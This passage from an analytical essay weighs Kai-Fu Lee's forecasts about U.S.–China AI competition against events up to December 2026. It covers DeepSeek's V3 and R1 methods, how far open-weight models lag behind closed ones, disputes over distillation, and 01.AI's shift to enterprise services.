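Calling the work engineering would not support Lee's thesis either. OpenAI would then be the period's leading implementer, using a method that Google had published. The conditional claim would hold, but the China comparison would fail, because the companies that applied the method best were American. If the work was discovery, Lee's condition was not met, and these years provide little evidence about who implements better. His hedge that a breakthrough would probably favour the United States would then have been correct.

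### What Lee conceded in 2024

The moderator at the Economic Club asked Lee how someone with his experience had been caught off guard. Lee replied that he had thought "five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed", and that OpenAI had been proven right. He had found it inconceivable that general intelligence could emerge from predicting the next word of the world's text. In his defence, he said that *AI 2041*, a book he co-wrote in 2021, had described what such systems could do. He had not expected them so soon, or from these algorithms.

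This concession went further than his hedges of 2018, when he allowed that a breakthrough might come. In 2024 he admitted that he had also overestimated how many breakthroughs were necessary, which means he had underestimated how far engineers could take an already published method.

Lee stood by his view that the United States was better at innovation and China at execution. If AI was in an execution phase, he said, China would "surely catch up". If more innovations were coming, the United States would keep its lead, and would keep it longer if companies held their innovations "behind corporate walls". In 2018 he had expected openness to prevail, but he now joked that OpenAI should rename itself "Closed AI".

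In this form the claim is hard to refute, because a Chinese success would show that the execution phase had arrived and an American success would show that it had not. The claim is useful as a forecast only if someone can tell which phase comes next, and Lee misjudged that in 2018 and 2020.

### The cost of being pragmatic

At Stanford, Lee said China had started late because very few of its large companies would pay for work on transformers, which needed a great many graphics processors and had no proven use or profit. Chinese researchers were as excited about transformers as American ones, he said, but those at Baidu and Alibaba could not get the thousand or more processors they needed. Venture capital firms like his own could not afford them. Lee said he had gone "on a crusade" to persuade the large companies, without success. The first buyer of a thousand processors was a government-backed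 institute in Beijing, which trained a group of researchers who later spread through the industry. By his account, the large companies took the technology seriously only when ChatGPT appeared.

He blamed pragmatism, which *AI Superpowers* had counted among China's strengths. It can explain both outcomes. A company that insists on a visible route to profit will do well when the method already works and the task is to find customers, but it will hesitate when it can learn what a method can do only by spending heavily on it.

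If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a company that tested a transformer at small scale would have seen only a fraction of its full-scale advantage, so a cautious trial might not have helped. The scaling laws offered some guidance after January 2020, but they were measured trends that nobody could explain, and a finance director could reasonably have refused that year to stake a large budget on them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presented the first theory to predict the exponents for real text, and it covers only the case in which data is the limit.

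Lee gave this explanation from memory, five years or more after the decisions, and it reflects well on him because he says he argued for the other side. His examples are also inconsistent, since he named Microsoft among the companies willing to bet on the unproven technology and later in the talk called it pragmatic. Perhaps access to money and processors mattered more than temperament. But if he is even partly right, pragmatism is not purely an advantage for China. It helps a country exploit each new method but makes it slower to adopt the next one, so its value depends on how often breakthroughs come and how quickly latecomers can catch up.

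### The verdict in January 2025

By the start of 2025, Lee's critics thought the matter was nearly settled. The Wire China (2025) reported in a profile of Lee that China produced more AI papers and patents than any other country, but that its AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and about as large as Britain's. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, said the prediction of Chinese leadership seemed "premature" and that the United States dominated in both influential research and products. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a story, which he called apocryphal, about a senior Chinese official phoning Lee to ask why the Americans came up with ChatGPT. Bernard Leong, an AI entrepreneur in Singapore, was milder. He thought Lee's claim would "need more time" in generative AI (systems that produce text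 or images) because China was still following American technology.

In September 2018 Lee had expected China to pull ahead in implementation within four or five years, so it was reasonable for critics to judge his forecast after more than six. When The Wire China published its profile on 19 January 2025, their criticism was well supported on language models and the companies built on them. They said less about consumer apps, where his case had always been strongest. The profile quoted him predicting that week that 2025 would be the year of AI apps and that China would "shine again". It also reported, in his favour, that China accounted for 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers, up from 29 percent in 2019. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the day after the profile was published.

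## DeepSeek, open models and renewed talk of research, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, at a reported cost that startled American companies. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its parameters and run it. In March, Lee told Reuters that Chinese companies were now about three months behind in some core technologies. R1 seemed to support his thesis, but how strongly depends on whether DeepSeek had applied known methods or found new ones.

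### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a language model it had released the month before. V3 is still a transformer, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), with 671 billion parameters. It uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, because much of the network consists of separate parts called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert, picks the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. If the router keeps picking the same experts, some processors have too much to do while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead added a correction to each expert's score:

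selection score of expert i = sᵢ + bᵢ

Here sᵢ measures how well the expert suits the token. After every training step, a program lowers bᵢ a little if the expert received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. The correction affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones, and had the processors exchange data while they calculated. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million processor hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. By the 6 × N × D formula, counting only the active parameters, V3 took about ten times as much computation as GPT-3. Although V3 was cheap for its size, few start-ups could have trained it.

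For R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs instead of supplying the right words. The V3 base model generated 16 answers to each problem. A program checked the final results, for instance by comparing a number or running code, and gave each answer a reward r. It then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

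Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training made answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each of those earns a reward of 1, A is about +1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, A is zero for every answer.

At this stage nobody gave the model examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The answers also mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read, so the team added worked examples and more training to make R1. The reasoning work cost $294,000 at the same rental price, about 5 percent of what V3 cost. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level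 science questions, compared with 75.7 percent for OpenAI's o1, and narrowly beat o1 on a programming test.

V3 is close to what Lee meant by implementation, though it included several clever inventions. R1 is closer to a discovery. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the method, so DeepSeek knew that such a model was possible but not how to build one. Its researchers found a method that needed no human-written reasoning, and published it. In 2024 Lee had worried that American companies would keep their lead longer by hiding their innovations, but R1 suggests that hiding them delays competitors by only months.

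R1 offers less support for Lee's argument about data. Guo and colleagues concluded that the method needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. None of these comes from having hundreds of millions of app users. The method also works poorly for tasks such as writing, where no simple rule separates good answers from bad ones.

### Geniuses and a study group

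Lee gave the thesis its present form at Stanford in December 2025, in *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World*. He compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to four geniuses competing for a Nobel Prize. Each believes that the first to build artificial general intelligence will leave everyone else with nothing, so each spends heavily and keeps its models closed. Chinese companies, he said, are "more of a study group". They compete, but they publish their models and learn from one another and from the Americans.

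Lee expected an American company to arrive first and nearly everyone else to follow within six to twelve months. He asked why anyone would then spend a trillion dollars on experiments when a billion was enough to learn from the people who did. The companies could then compete on business models. He called this "a complete continuity" with *AI Superpowers*. He also expected Americans to make most of the breakthroughs and the Chinese to spread them through open models, especially to poorer countries.

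Lee repeated the argument in November 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (2026). He said the United States was "way ahead" on breakthroughs, but nobody should doubt that Chinese companies would find a way to make money. He denied that American export controls on chips were the main reason for these companies' frugality, but said the controls had shaped their strategy. The reason matters because companies that are frugal by choice can spend more when they need to, which doesn't help if they can't buy the chips.

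Lee's current argument continues the one in his 2018 book, but he has dropped much of it. He argued then that implementers would win because no breakthrough was coming. Now he expects breakthroughs to keep coming and argues that followers can absorb each one quickly. This is a stronger form of the conditional claim, and it no longer depends on the premise that there will be no breakthroughs. It does depend on the followers' lag staying short and on someone else continuing to pay for the discoveries.

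### How far behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, and a closed model from Anthropic had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

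Other measurements give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared models' cybersecurity scores. Epoch AI's October newsletter, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported the result.

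| What the estimate covers | Source | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lee's own estimate, for Chinese open models | Quiroz-Gutierrez | November 2026 | 6 to 12 months |

Lee's guess is the most pessimistic of the four. All of them probably understate the gap between the laboratories themselves, since American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

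A lag of a few months can also mean a noticeable difference in ability. Mozilla found that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). For open models the doubling time was 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla also observed that the gap resets with every round of releases. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

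American companies have followed quickly too. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure when it was released in 2024, while R1 was 130 days behind at its release. The makers of the best open models have since changed, and the leading American open model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in another issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Epoch also estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. New capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months, so the sevenfold gap between the two countries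 equals about two years of growth, while Chinese companies are only months behind in models.

Some of that difference is unsurprising. The scaling laws of 2020 imply that seven times the computing power lowers a model's loss by only about 9 percent. Many of the chips in America run models for customers instead of training new ones, and Lee pointed out that ByteDance can train abroad. The rest must come from better engineering, or from learning from what the leaders have already found.

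### Distillation

Distillation is the most direct way to learn from a leader. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Guo and colleagues trained six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by an intermediate version of R1. The smaller models then reasoned better than the standard versions.

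Whether DeepSeek had done the same with OpenAI's models is disputed. Guo and colleagues wrote that V3's base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up some of their abilities indirectly, but the team denied deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of that training. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

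The R1 experiment gives some support to the second view. Its main training stage rewarded correct answers and did not copy anyone's reasoning, so distillation cannot explain the whole improvement. The experiment provides little evidence about the other five companies or about what DeepSeek did later.

Lee listed distillation at Stanford among the ways a follower might keep up, so it doesn't contradict him. But the more Chinese companies depend on it, the weaker their short lag and low costs are as evidence of skill in implementation. Heavy dependence would mean that the Americans are partly subsidizing those low costs and could reduce the subsidy by restricting access to their models.

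### Who gets paid

Lee concludes that followers win on business models, but so far the largest new revenues have gone to companies that both make discoveries and sell products. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026 and credited coding and other work by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks. Fortune, citing a company filing, reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. Selling at that scale is implementation, and Lee's 2018 scheme had no obvious place for a laboratory that also made discoveries.

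Open models may yet cut into that revenue. Cloutier and colleagues thought that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In September Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. Investors worry that cheap models this close to the frontier will destroy the leaders' profit margins. That would be a victory for open-model developers, but they would have less to learn from if the leaders could no longer pay for their experiments.

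Lee has good evidence for the reach of Chinese open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and effective. According to The Record, the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and called the trend a security risk. But in these cases Americans built products on Chinese models, which nearly reverses the roles Lee assigned the two countries in 2018. An open model can also spread around the world without earning its developer much.

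Lee admits that China is behind in business software. At Stanford he described a virtuous circle in the United States, where companies pay well for AI tools, the toolmakers pay the laboratories, and the laboratories build better models. He said China lacked this circle and called that a huge disadvantage for now. He thought Chinese companies were six or seven years behind in using cloud computing, and that their chief executives disliked paying much for software. Progress had been slow in manufacturing, China's most important industry. This fits Ding's argument about diffusion fairly well. Lee still expected China to lead in consumer apps and in gadgets such as AI glasses, and predicted that ByteDance would become the most powerful consumer-app company in the world.

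### Lee's own company

Lee founded 01.AI in 2023 to build large language models. By his account, it had the best open model after about six months and the best-performing model in China after about fourteen. He then stopped training the largest models. He said at Stanford that American companies were heading towards budgets of a trillion dollars and Chinese ones towards a billion, and that he "saw no prospect of raising a billion dollars". Other Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, were also getting very good. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, describes the decision as conceding the race after DeepSeek.

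01.AI now sends engineers to work inside other companies, where they build AI agents for central tasks such as raising a retailer's sales or a mine's output. This approach is modelled on that of Palantir, an American data company. Customers cover the costs and pay much more only if the project succeeds. Lee said that 01.AI could take on four or five such customers at a time and would be content if half the projects worked.

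According to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026), 01.AI closed its public model service in September 2026 and now adapts DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models for businesses. In October it agreed to take hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors and to put its headquarters in Hangzhou's Linping district. Stanciuc reported in July that the company planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027.

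The company's change of course is what Lee's thesis recommends. When good models are free, a small company is better off applying them than building another. Its customers fit the thesis less well, since about half its revenue comes from outside China, and Lee said foreign companies were willing to pay substantially more. It is also selling in the field where he thinks China is weakest, and it relies on the patience of good engineers, without a large amount of usage data.

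### Back to research?

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divided the field's history differently in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on better results from more data and larger networks. He said the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. Training text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Sutskever had left OpenAI to found a research company, so, like Lee in 2018, he had a stake in his account.

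His age of scaling resembles Lee's age of implementation, except that the scarce input was computing power and American laboratories led it. If he is right that a lack of new ideas now limits progress, Lee's caveat applies again, and the United States should benefit first.

The reply is that scaling still improves models. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch's index than an earlier trend in reasoning models would have predicted. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that scaling has stopped working, though they do not separate the effect of more computing power from that of better ideas. Lee seems to take both sides seriously. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), he expressed surprise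 at how far scaling and reinforcement learning had gone, and advised doctoral students either to work with companies that have the computers or to invent a successor to the transformer.

Results in mathematics from late 2026 suggest that discovery may also come to depend on computing power and engineering. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A laboratory can tolerate failing on nine problems in ten when each attempt uses only computing time. Understanding AI reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, so expert judgement still mattered, but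 Lee had assumed in 2018 that breakthroughs came from a small number of exceptional people. If laboratories can increasingly produce breakthroughs by using more processors, the country with most of the processors gains an advantage in discovery as well. Mathematics is an especially favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug still has to go through trials.
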